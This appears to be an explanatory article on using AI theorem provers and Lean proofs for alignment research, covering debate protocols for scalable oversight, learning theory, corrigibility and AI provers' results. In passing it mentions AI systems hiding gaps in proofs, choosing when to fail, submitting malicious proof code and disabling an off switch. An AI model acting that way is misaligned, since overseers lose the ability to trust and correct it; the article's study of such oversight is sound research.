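# Using AI to prove theorems for AI safety

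## What is a machine-checked proof, and why would AI safety want one?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when they can't check what it does. Most of this work is experimental. Researchers train models, test them and look for misbehaviour. A smaller group wants to prove theorems, for instance about what a learning system will do on data it wasn't trained on, or about when a weak judge can supervise a stronger system. Until recently, people had to find and check these proofs themselves. AI systems can now prove hard theorems and write the proofs in a form that a computer checks step by step, so some alignment researchers propose giving these systems their open mathematical questions. How much that could achieve depends partly on what a machine-checked proof guarantees.

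### Tests and theorems

Suppose engineers run a system a million times, on inputs drawn at random from the conditions they expect, and see no failures. They can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that under those conditions it fails less than about three times in a million. (At a failure rate of p, the chance of N clean runs is (1 − p)^N, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/N.) This bound is useful, but they can infer little from it about any particular untested input, and nothing about inputs from other conditions, such as those an attacker picks because they are strange.

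Number theory has a well-known example of how far tests can mislead. In 1919 George Pólya asked whether, for every whole number n above 1, at least half of the numbers up to n have an odd number of prime factors (counting repeats). This is true for every n up to 906,150,256 but false for 906,150,257.

A proof that a claim holds for every n covers all the cases, including those nobody will ever compute, but only under the proof's assumptions. A theorem about a program that receives whole numbers doesn't cover what happens when a broken sensor sends something else or a hardware fault corrupts the memory. The same limit applies to software verification in general. In the forum thread *Is anyone working on formally verified AI toolchains?*, one commenter points out that formal methods can show that a program meets its specification even in odd edge cases, but that experienced practitioners sometimes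 get the specification wrong.

### A theorem in three lines

A proof assistant is a program in which definitions, theorems and proofs take the form of code, and which checks every step of a proof. There are many of them. The most popular among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, and most current AI theorem proving uses it too. Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

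```
def cap (x : Nat) : Nat := min x 100
theorem cap_le (x : Nat) : cap x ≤ 100 :=
  Nat.min_le_right x 100
```

Suppose this describes the controller of a medical pump, which receives a request for x units of a drug and should never deliver more than 100. The first line defines a function, `cap`, that takes a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) and returns the smaller of that number and 100. The second line is the statement to be proved, that `cap x` is at most 100 for every natural number x. The third line is the proof. It cites a fact from Lean's library, that the smaller of two numbers is never greater than the right-hand one, and applies it to x and 100.

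In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is an expression, so checking a proof means checking that the expression has that type, as Yang, Poesia and colleagues explain in *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024). In the example, the expression on the third line has the type `min x 100 ≤ 100`. The checker replaces `cap x` in the statement with its definition, gets the same type, and accepts the proof. If someone changes the 100 in the statement to 50, the types no longer match and the checker rejects the proof. No valid proof of the altered statement exists, because it is false when `x` is 51.

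Lean's kernel does this checking. *What is the kernel?*, a chapter of a guide to writing one's own Lean checker, describes it as the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check them. Longer proofs usually consist of tactics, which are commands outside the kernel that break the current goal into simpler goals until none are left. Some tactics are complicated programs with bugs of their own. But each tactic has to produce an expression that the kernel then checks, so according to Lean's official manual, a buggy tactic doesn't threaten the soundness of the whole system.

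People rarely write a long proof in one go, and Lean has a placeholder for the missing parts, the word `sorry`:

```
theorem cap_le (x : Nat) : cap x ≤ 100 := sorry
```

This compiles with a warning, and later theorems can use `cap_le` as if someone had proved it. The word `sorry` uses an axiom called `sorryAx`, which, according to the Lean manual, "can be used to prove anything", so the false version with 50 would also compile. A reader can catch this by typing `#print axioms cap_le`, which lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. For finished work, the list normally contains at most three standard axioms.

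The placeholder is also a convenient way to pose a problem to a student or an AI prover (a system that searches for proofs, usually a language model that gets feedback from a proof assistant). The tutorial chapter *Artificial Intelligence* does this with a result about incentives. Its code defines an auction with two sealed bids in which the higher bidder wins and pays the lower bid. It then states that no bid ever does better than bidding one's true value, and leaves `sorry` where the proof should go.

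### Three jobs, one of them checked

Someone has to write the definitions, state the theorem, and prove it. The kernel checks the proof against the statement. It also checks that the definitions and statement are well formed, which rules out errors such as comparing a number with a function, but it can't check that they mean what their author intended.

A proof about the pump can pass even when the definition or the theorem is wrong. Suppose the programmer defines `cap x` as 0 for every x. The theorem is still true and a one-line proof still passes, but the pump never delivers anything. Or suppose the definition is right but the theorem says `≤ 1000` instead of `≤ 100`. That is also true and provable, but it doesn't protect a patient for whom 200 units would be fatal. And if the safe limit is really 80, the patient is in danger even though all three original lines are free of errors. *Validating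 a Lean Proof*, a chapter of the Lean Language Reference, tells users to separate the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what its statement means. Real safety claims are much harder to state than a dose limit, and the ways a formal statement can fail to capture them need a separate discussion.

A shared library saves much of the work of writing definitions. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, began in 2017. Yang and colleagues counted 82,847 definitions and 161,483 theorems in it in 2024. By October 2026, it had over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems from more than 700 contributors, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Someone with a question about prime numbers can import Mathlib's definitions and trust that experts have looked at them, but questions about AI oversight often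 require writing new definitions first.

AI can also help with that by translating ordinary mathematical writing, such as a paper, into formal statements and proofs in a language like Lean. This is called autoformalization. For comparison, Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing, reports that formalizing that proof took about 20 work-years of human labour. Autoformalization can cover all three jobs, but it doesn't change which of them the kernel checks, so a mistranslated definition can still compile.

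### Why proving suits AI

Reinforcement learning, the method behind much recent progress in AI, improves a model by scoring its attempts. For an essay or a research plan, the score has to come from a person or another model, and both make mistakes that the model being trained can learn to exploit. Mathematics problems with numerical answers are easier to score, because a program can compare the answer with a key. But research mathematics consists mostly of proofs. Yang and colleagues note that almost all the problems in a well-known school competition have numerical answers, while none of the Millennium Prize Problems do.

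A proof assistant can score any attempted proof as passed or failed, even when nobody knows a solution to the problem, and it returns an error message when a step fails. Successful proofs can be added to the training data. Language models can also add to the supply of problems. AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, practised on Lean statements that a language model had produced from about a million ordinary problems, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026).

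Machine-checked proofs also appeal to alignment researchers because of what logicians call the de Bruijn criterion: if a small kernel checks the finished proof, nobody needs to worry about errors in the search that produced it. A person, a tactic, or an AI system that its own developers suspect of deceiving them can do the search. Few other products of such a system have this property. A research plan or a long argument from a very capable AI could persuade its readers and still be wrong. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro build a whole safety programme on this difference, arguing that even the most powerful AI "can't fake safety by proving an incorrect theorem". That is true of theorems, but deciding whether a given theorem amounts to safety falls under the two jobs that the kernel leaves to people.

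In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) describes a division of labour in which the verifier checks the proof and a human checks whether the statement is the right one to prove. He presents this as a form of scalable oversight, meaning methods by which weaker judges supervise stronger AI systems. The human has less to check because a statement can be much shorter than its proof. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, can be stated in one line, but its proof runs to hundreds of pages. Miranda also warns that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof.

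On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could read that much in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that specialists had vetted. Volunteers put that statement alone into a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Several checkers, written by different authors in different programming languages, then verified the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that the main theorems rely only on the three standard axioms and that one independent kernel checked the whole proof in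 under half an hour. None of these checks depended on how Alpöge or the AI had found the argument.

It did require more than running Lean once. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. Lean code can perform arbitrary actions on a computer while it compiles, and it can change how Lean interprets a statement. In the manual's strictest procedure, a person therefore writes the statement in a trusted file. A tool called comparator then compiles the proof in isolation, exports it and checks it against that file. The kernel can also be at fault. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, mentions in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that Lean has had a soundness bug, an error that could let a false theorem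 through. Running several independent kernels makes it much less likely that one such bug determines the result. Readers then have to trust a few small programs and one short statement, which many people can inspect, rather than the person or AI that found the proof.

### Where the proposal came from

The idea of an untrusted AI that outputs only proofs predates systems capable of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the alignment field, sketched it in a dialogue, *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*. One character proposes an AI that proves theorems fixed in advance and sends the proofs to a verifier, which prints a single 0 or 1 and is then destroyed. The other grants that this might be safe but says it is now useless, because the hard part of alignment mathematics is thinking up the theorems. In a later debate, quoted in *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, Yudkowsky said that if proving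 some theorem could by itself save the world, that line of research would "immediately trump everything else", but he knew of no such theorem.

The practical version dates from late December 2024, when an undergraduate posted an essay called *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*. It argued that theoretical work could be worthwhile even if powerful AI is close, whereas many safety researchers thought theory was too slow to be worth much unless powerful AI was decades away. The essay's argument rested on AI abilities arriving at different times. Formal mathematics has an unusually clean training signal, AlphaProof had already reached medal standard, and OpenAI's o3 model had just improved sharply on a benchmark of difficult mathematics. The essay therefore predicted that models would have near-superhuman skill at writing Lean proofs within months, while still being comparatively poor at planning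 long projects. Researchers could then put questions to something like a brilliant PhD student on demand, and the scarce skill would be posing those questions.

The essay gave the field two to three months to prepare and named two tasks. One was to agree on formal definitions in every area that alignment theory touches, without spending time formally proving known results. The other was to write banks of 100 to 1,000 questions per researcher, so that nobody would lose a week or two wondering what to ask when the models came out. The essay also insisted on Lean for every theoretical result from an AI, arguing that models at the time tended to hide or play down gaps in proofs they couldn't finish, and that these gaps would get harder to spot as models improved.

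One commenter agreed with the general direction but disputed the timetable. The commenter said the period could easily last several years, since there was little evidence that OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, had improved at anything beyond mathematics and coding.

The commenter was closer on timing. In September 2025, well after the predicted window should have opened, people still had to step in whenever an AI system got stuck formalizing the prime number theorem, a nineteenth-century result. A year later, Hales reports, Anthropic's system formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The essay correctly predicted that checked mathematics would move fast, but its timing was off by a year or more. Its preparations had stalled long before then. When another reader asked about the question bank, the author replied that there wasn't one because Lean still had no definitions for most of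 what the questions would cover.

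## Which mathematical results does alignment research want?

The 2024 essay's question bank stalled for lack of definitions, but the shortage is uneven. Alignment researchers already have exact statements of some of the results they want, and proofs of several. For others, nobody has written down what the theorem would be. The results also differ in what they would let someone conclude: that a weak judge can trust the outcome of a contest between stronger AI systems, that training will produce the intended behaviour, that an agent with certain goals will act in a certain way, or that some approach can't work. (A proof about one deployed system also needs a description of its surroundings, which raises problems of its own.)

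The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, has funded this kind of work. *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (Irving, 2025) describes a £15 million fund and a conference meant to bring more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and other areas of theory into AI safety. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, a page of its research agenda, UK AISI calls for both guarantees and impossibility results about scalable oversight.

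### Debate as a game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems on a zero-sum game. Two debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the winner. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that honesty is the best strategy for both debaters.

Suppose Alice and Bob debate how many primes there are below 2^100, a 31-digit number. The judge can quickly test whether one number is prime but can't test them all. Alice states a total for the whole range and one for each half, and the judge checks that the halves add up. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 100 rounds they are down to a single number, which the judge tests. Bob can always win if Alice's first total was wrong,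 but he can't win if it was right and she stays honest.

The general theorem replaces the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a program can answer the questions in the class P. If an AI gives it evidence to check, it can also confirm the right answers to questions in the class NP, such as whether a large sudoku grid has a solution. Each further round of argument and counterargument can let it judge harder questions. Irving and colleagues prove that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, over polynomially many steps, gives the right answer. PSPACE contains every problem a computer could solve with polynomial memory, however long it took.

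This would allow people to supervise systems that solve much harder problems than they can, but the theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P, although most complexity theorists think it is. If the two were equal, the judge could in principle do without the debaters. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy and don't expect practical learning algorithms to solve everything in PSPACE.

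### When the honest side has limited computing power

Unlimited computing power is a strong assumption, because an honest debater can need far more of it than a liar. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody has published a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but has to guess which, and after a few rounds of splitting he has almost certainly guessed wrong. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had appeared in debate experiments.

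Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, require the honest side to have an efficient winning strategy, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. They represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers yes-or-no questions. In their protocol, Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks that step. If the computation takes T steps and some steps query the oracle with questions of length l, then, up to constant factors, the honest debater needs T log T time and the judge needs l log T. The judge consults people a fixed number of times, however large T is.

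People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the paper also has a version with random answers. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods. She must state how likely a human rater is to agree with her, say 75 per cent. If Bob objects, raters look at that one study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75 per cent. This version also assumes that if the probabilities of the oracle's answers shift by at most p, the probability of the final result shifts by at most Kp, for some number K. The judge then needs on the order of K² human judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved this theorem in Lean, mainly to learn the language. They advise readers who are unsure about the constants to trust the Lean version over the paper.

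*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a judge has to read by counting the bits of the input and the debate that the judge must inspect. If a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. For a circuit of about a billion gates, that is 33 bits.

This paper also poses the open problem of finding a yes-or-no function of n bits, computable in polynomial time, for which the judge must inspect at least log₂ n + 6 bits. The upper bound implies that any circuit for such a function would need at least 8n gates. In February 2026, the best known lower bound for a function of this kind was about 5n, so a solution would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity. The problem is a convenient target for an AI prover because its definitions are short. A solution would matter much less for safety, since it would show only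 that some judges need to read a few more bits.

### Arguments that depend on one weak step

The 2023 protocols avoid obfuscated arguments, but they require Alice to write out her whole argument in a form that people could check in full, given enough time. For a large piece of software, she would have to explain how and why every part works. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) lets her break a claim into subclaims and expand only one of them. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim instead of having to find the flaw. Alice must then pick a subclaim where she thinks he is wrong and say whether his number is too high or too low. In the example with the factors, Bob can give each of q ranges a 1/q chance of containing a factor. If Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, she can't gain much by challenging his estimates.

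The protocol works for ρ-stable arguments, meaning that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose Alice can split a question into stable arguments, d levels deep, and can answer all the subclaims. If she is honest, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, on nearly all questions. If she is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that limits her average payoff to roughly that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly. Bob needs more computation than Alice by a factor that includes 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. For ten subclaims, 2^(3q) is about a billion, so the method suits arguments that split into a few parts at a time.

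An earlier preprint had an error in the main theorem because its definition of stability used the conditional probabilities of the subclaims instead of their individual probabilities. Three of the present authors found and fixed the error. Someone formalizing the original proof in Lean would have got stuck at the faulty step, which is a good reason to want machine-checked proofs in this field even when people can read the argument.

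In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues) gave a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, with a guarantee that holds on every individual question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had thought that a guarantee of this kind could hold only on average over many questions, and had listed making this precise as an open problem. In the new protocol, honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier.

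Suppose Alice says that a modelling assumption is sound because two thirds of the published papers on it are correct and support it. If there is really no majority, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching a lie by picking a paper at random from her two thirds. If she says instead that 50 papers out of 99 support it, a single error could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the rules, he can instead show that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses. In the two-thirds case ρ is 4, so with five levels of 99 subclaims Bob catches a lie in at least about one in 4^5 = 1,024 debates, whereas checking everything means looking at about 9.5 billion claims.

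Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Any such protocol needs on the order of ρ^d queries to find a flaw. To handle more delicate arguments, researchers will have to assume something about how people judge, for instance that their answers to related questions follow a pattern. Nobody has settled on an assumption, so there isn't yet a theorem to prove. UK AISI also has on its agenda the question of whether other models of bounded rationality would change the outcome of debates, but someone has to choose a model before there is a theorem to prove there either.

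These debate protocols handle some arguments badly, including mathematical proofs, because one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters supply Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate the rest.

### Guarantees about learning

The theorems about debate describe which strategies win, but they don't show that training will find those strategies. Showing that requires learning theory. An asymptotic guarantee is a theorem that, given enough data, training time and model capacity, a system will meet its specification in all but a fraction ε of cases, where ε shrinks towards zero as the resources grow.

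A regret bound shows how fast a learner improves. The learner's regret is its loss minus the loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Online gradient descent adjusts a choice slightly after each loss, and after T rounds its average regret is at most 3DG/(2√T), where D is the diameter of the set of choices and G is the steepest slope the loss can have. If D and G are both 1, the bound is 0.15 after 100 rounds and 0.015 after 10,000. The bound holds even if an adversary sets each loss after seeing the learner's choice, and the prover-estimator paper uses it to show that a good strategy for Bob exists. But it assumes convex (bowl-shaped) losses, and a neural network's loss isn't convex in its parameters.

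A low average failure rate does not determine which cases an AI system fails on. Learning theory usually treats failures as random, but a capable system might be able to choose when to fail, and fail only in the cases that matter most.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) apply learning theory to debate in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They argue that an AI's advantage over people probably comes less from raw computation than from facts it has learned, and that the complexity results therefore leave out the main problem. In their model, the debaters don't know the judge's standard. They see one verdict per question, never the correct answer, and are judged by how many questions they get wrong. Lechner and colleagues found cases where opposing debaters can't learn at all but cooperating ones make only a constant number of mistakes.

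They also show that a judge's errors can multiply the learner's mistakes. For every constant d above 1, there is a problem on which the best deterministic learner makes at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but on the order of d × k mistakes if the judge gets k rounds wrong. When d is 20, a judge who errs in 1 per cent of rounds could leave the learner wrong in about 20 per cent, up to a constant factor. By contrast, in ordinary online learning, where the correct answers are available afterwards, the learner's error rate eventually falls to about the rate of bad feedback. The d × k result is a worst case, and real questions may be easier, but it weakens any safety argument that relies on the judge being right most of the time.

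Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, studies which of several solutions a learner settles on. Irving wants more experts in several subjects, including the research group Timaeus's work in this area. Suppose two regions of a neural network's parameter space both fit the training data fairly well. For n training examples, Watanabe's formula gives each region a score of about nL + λ log n, where L is the region's loss and λ, the learning coefficient, measures its complexity. λ is lower when many nearby parameter settings do equally well. Bayesian learning favours the region with the lower score.

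Suppose one region has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 10, and the other has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 50. Bayesian learning favors the simpler region at first, but after about 43,000 examples it favors the more accurate one, so a little more data can suddenly change what the system has learned. Alignment researchers would like to use this to predict whether a network will learn the intended goal or one that only resembles it in training. Watanabe's theorem isn't enough for that, because it assumes exact Bayesian learning from independent examples, whereas developers train networks by gradient descent, and it doesn't cover new kinds of input. To prove a theorem connecting learning coefficients to a network's goals, researchers would first need to define those goals.

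Many guarantees for Bayesian learners assume that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the environment exactly, but no AI system can hold an exact description of a world that contains it. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, drops this assumption by making each hypothesis a set of probability distributions. One hypothesis might be that every even-numbered bit in a sequence is 0, with no claim about the odd-numbered bits. The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result over the set. Researchers want to prove that if such a partial description is true, the agent will eventually do at least as well as that result. Kosoy proved regret bounds of this type in 2024 for certain bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options.

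Choices that can't be undone are harder. If one of two buttons destroys the learner and nothing indicates which, no algorithm can have low regret in both possible worlds, so a guarantee has to assume some source of warning. In earlier work, Kosoy proved a regret bound for a learner that can hand decisions to an adviser who avoids such traps. The theorem assumes such an adviser and doesn't show whether people could fill that role for a system much more capable than they are.

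### Theorems about agents

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what agents, goals, beliefs and abstractions are. One topic is natural latents, an attempt to define the concepts that different agents would share. Another is quantilizers, which pick at random among a trusted source's better actions instead of always taking the best one. The field's best-known theorem may be the one on logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016.

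Ordinary probability theory requires a reasoner to be certain of every logical consequence of what it knows, but real reasoners aren't. Before anyone computes the quadrillionth decimal digit of pi, it is sensible to assign a 10 per cent probability that it is a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market in which a contract on a mathematical sentence pays one dollar if the sentence turns out to be true, and the prices serve as probabilities. They prove that an algorithm can set prices so that no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if a fast program can list a series of provable statements, their prices approach 1 along the list, even when the proofs are far too long to find in time.

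The theorem gives researchers a precise model of a reasoner with sensible beliefs about mathematics, including about its own future beliefs. But its guarantee has little practical use, because the beliefs become reasonable in the limit, with no useful bound on how long that takes, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use.

Corrigibility is the property of letting people correct an AI system or switch it off. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University proved several theorems about it in a version of the off-switch game. In this game, a robot can wait for a human's approval, act anyway or disable its off switch, and each player may know things that the other doesn't. Nayebi's agent scores its actions on five separate scales, in strict order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The weights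 differ enough that gains on lower-priority scales never make up for a loss on a higher one. For example, if failing to defer loses at least 1 point and the other four scales can add at most 50 points in total, multiplying the deference score by more than 50 ensures that deferring always scores higher.

Under these conditions, the agent's best policy is corrigible. A further theorem, which covers many steps, shows that the bound on the probability of failure grows in proportion to the agent's errors in learning the scales and in planning, not exponentially.

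A known weakness of strict priorities is that an agent that looks far ahead may never act on the lower ones, because almost any action slightly changes the long-run chance of satisfying the top one. Nayebi's safety scales avoid this by testing only the next step. The agent can satisfy the deference scale by waiting for approval, without predicting anything. But the theorems assume an agent that maximizes these scores. They don't show how to train a neural network to do that, or how to make sure it ignores long-term effects where it should.

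### What impossibility results are good for

An impossibility theorem can save researchers from working on something that can't succeed. It can also show which assumption they need to change, as in the history of debate. The 1992 theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE by interrogating a single untrusted prover, without a second debater. But as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper, the theorem fails once the computation can consult a black box, and human judgement is a black box in models of debate. Adding a second debater to oppose the first gets around the problem.

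Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no single-prover protocol can efficiently verify every computation that consults a black box. If the result depends on every one of the box's answers, the judge has to check them all. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) therefore considers robust computations, in which changing up to a fraction ε of the answers leaves the result the same. One AI prover is enough for these. In one version, the judge needs on the order of 1/ε queries, or around a hundred when ε is 1 per cent, provided that the AI can't break the protocol's cryptography. Requiring robustness is reasonable when the answers come from people, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that one mistake could overturn isn't very reliable. The paper suggests making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people.

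A developer might want to show that an AI's answer is right without revealing the evidence behind it. One theorem rules out hiding such evidence in single-prover protocols. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) extends this result to debate by showing that a debate with an efficient honest opponent reduces to a protocol with one prover, so adding this second debater doesn't help hide the evidence.

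*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) looks for limits that apply to any alignment method. In its model, N agents, some human and some AI, consider M objectives. Each objective scores every possible state of a task from 0 to 1, and each agent has its own beliefs about how likely the states are. The agents exchange messages until, with probability above 1 − δ, their expected scores differ by at most ε on every objective. Nayebi proves that for some objectives and beliefs, any protocol needs at least on the order of M × N² × log(1/ε) bits, however fast or rational the agents are.

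The set-up allows for different starting beliefs, which is important because we can't assume that people and AI systems start with the same ones. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, cites Scott Aaronson's result that two agents who start with the same beliefs need only on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however many states there are.

Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that people should agree on a short list instead. The general bound alone doesn't establish this. For a million objectives, two agents and an ε of 1 per cent, it comes to about 27 million bits, ignoring the constant factor. A training set of 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) holds roughly 10^15 bits. The bound counts bits from any source, including training data, which supplies many of them with little extra effort. The number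 of objectives becomes a serious obstacle only when it is astronomically large, for example if every possible state needs its own objective.

The number of states, D, is a bigger worry, since just a hundred yes-or-no features make 2^100 states. Nayebi proves a stronger lower bound, with a term proportional to D, for protocols in which the agents first build a set of shared beliefs by a particular method and no message changes their beliefs too abruptly. Another kind of protocol might do better, but the result still supports Nayebi's practical advice to concentrate oversight on the states where a failure would do the most harm, because covering all D states evenly is hopeless.

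Nayebi's work on corrigibility includes a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every agent that an attacker might have modified, whether the agent will ever violate the safety conditions. However, an efficient randomized check is possible over a limited number of steps. This favours repeated short audits over a single certificate meant to be permanent.

| Result | What it would let someone conclude | Status |
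|---|---|---|
| Debate decides every problem in PSPACE | A weak judge can supervise unlimited, perfectly playing debaters | Proved |
| PSPACE is larger than P | Debate really does extend what the judge can settle | Stated precisely, open |
| Doubly efficient debate | The honest side can win with limited computing power if it writes out the whole argument | Proved; the version with random human answers also has a Lean proof |
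| Debate over stable arguments | The honest side can win without expanding the whole argument | Proved |
| A polynomial-time function for which the judge must inspect log₂ n + 6 bits | Some easily computed answers cost the judge slightly more reading | Stated precisely; open in February 2026 |
| Debate that exploits patterns in human judgement | People can judge more delicate arguments | Not yet stated precisely |
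| Regret bound for online gradient descent | A learner with convex losses approaches the best fixed choice | Proved |
| Debate training produces honest neural networks | The winning strategies are ones that training finds | Not yet stated precisely |
| Watanabe's formula | Which solution Bayesian learning prefers as data grows | Proved |
| Learning coefficients predict a network's goals | Training will produce the intended goal | Not yet stated precisely |
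| Infra-Bayesian regret bounds for certain bandit problems | A learner can do well with only a partial description of its environment | Proved |
| Existence of a logical inductor | A computable reasoner can have sensible beliefs about unproved mathematics | Proved |
| Corrigibility in the off-switch game | An agent with the right priorities accepts correction | Proved |
| Training produces an agent with those priorities | A real system accepts correction | Not yet stated precisely |
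| Communication lower bound for agreement | Some sets of objectives are costly to agree on by any method | Proved |

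## How do AI systems prove theorems, and how far have they got?

Two open problems in the table already have exact statements: whether PSPACE is larger than P, and whether some easily computed function requires the judge to read log₂ n + 6 bits. Once these statements are written in Lean, a researcher can give them to an AI prover. The prover might write Lean from the start and use the error messages to revise its attempts, or it might look for a proof in ordinary mathematical prose and then translate it into Lean. Most of the famous results of 2026 began in prose, but there is better evidence about provers that start in Lean, because Google DeepMind published its failures as well as its successes.

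### Searching for a proof in Lean

AlphaProof set the pattern in 2024. *SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first model to prove olympiad-level problems in Lean. Its search resembles that of AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. A neural network looks at the current goal and suggests tactics. Lean runs each tactic and returns either the remaining goals or an error message. The search concentrates on the most promising partial proofs until one has no goals left. If Lean's kernel accepts the proof, the network trains on its steps and becomes more likely to suggest similar ones. It can then prove harder theorems, whose proofs supply more training data. Some language models, such as Kimina Prover and Goedel Prover, also learned by reinforcement learning, but they write a whole proof at a time.

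By 2026, general-purpose language models could write Lean well enough to prove theorems without this special training. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a very simple agent built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The user supplies a file with the definitions, the theorem, a `sorry` where the proof should go, and markers around the parts the agent may edit. Gemini reasons about the problem and edits the proof, Lean compiles the file, and any error message goes into the next prompt. If a session ends with a `sorry` still in the file, Gemini adds a comment about what it has learned, and a new session starts from there. Gemini's parameters never change, so only the file carries what it has learned into the next session.

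The DeepMind team also built a fuller version in which the agent can send small goals to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message. In this version, ten copies of the agent share a pool of unfinished proofs. The kernel can't determine which of two unfinished proofs is closer to working, so a cheaper model compares them for plausibility, clarity and novelty and gives them Elo ratings, as used in chess. The agents spend more time on the highly rated proofs.

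### Nine Erdős problems

An online catalogue lists more than 1,200 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. When DeepMind ran its test, a public collection had Lean statements for 353 open ones. The full agent tried them all, with a limit of 3,000 sessions per problem, and solved nine, or about 2.5 per cent. Experts then confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original questions. The nine results come from seven numbered problems, two of which have two parts each. Two of the nine are variants of the catalogue's main question. Two of the questions had been open since 1970.

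Problem 125 shows how the agent works. Let A be the set of whole numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on), and let B be the same in base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). The problem is whether the share of numbers up to N that equal a member of A plus a member of B stays above some fixed positive level as N grows.

It doesn't, because some powers of 3 are close to powers of 4. For example, 3^5 is 243 and 4^4 is 256. The largest member of A below 243 is 121 and the largest member of B below 256 is 85, so sums of these smaller members stop at 206. Any sum with a larger member is at least 243, so no number from 207 to 242 is a sum. The agent's proof uses near-matches like this repeatedly to show that at some sizes the share gets as close to zero as one likes.

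The Lean file had a blank for the answer as well as the proof. The agent filled in "False" and split the proof into four lemmas, and AlphaProof proved three of them in ten minutes. The agent classed the fourth as too big and split it into a lemma for finding matching powers, another for finding the gaps, and a last step that combines them. AlphaProof proved all of these in under three minutes.

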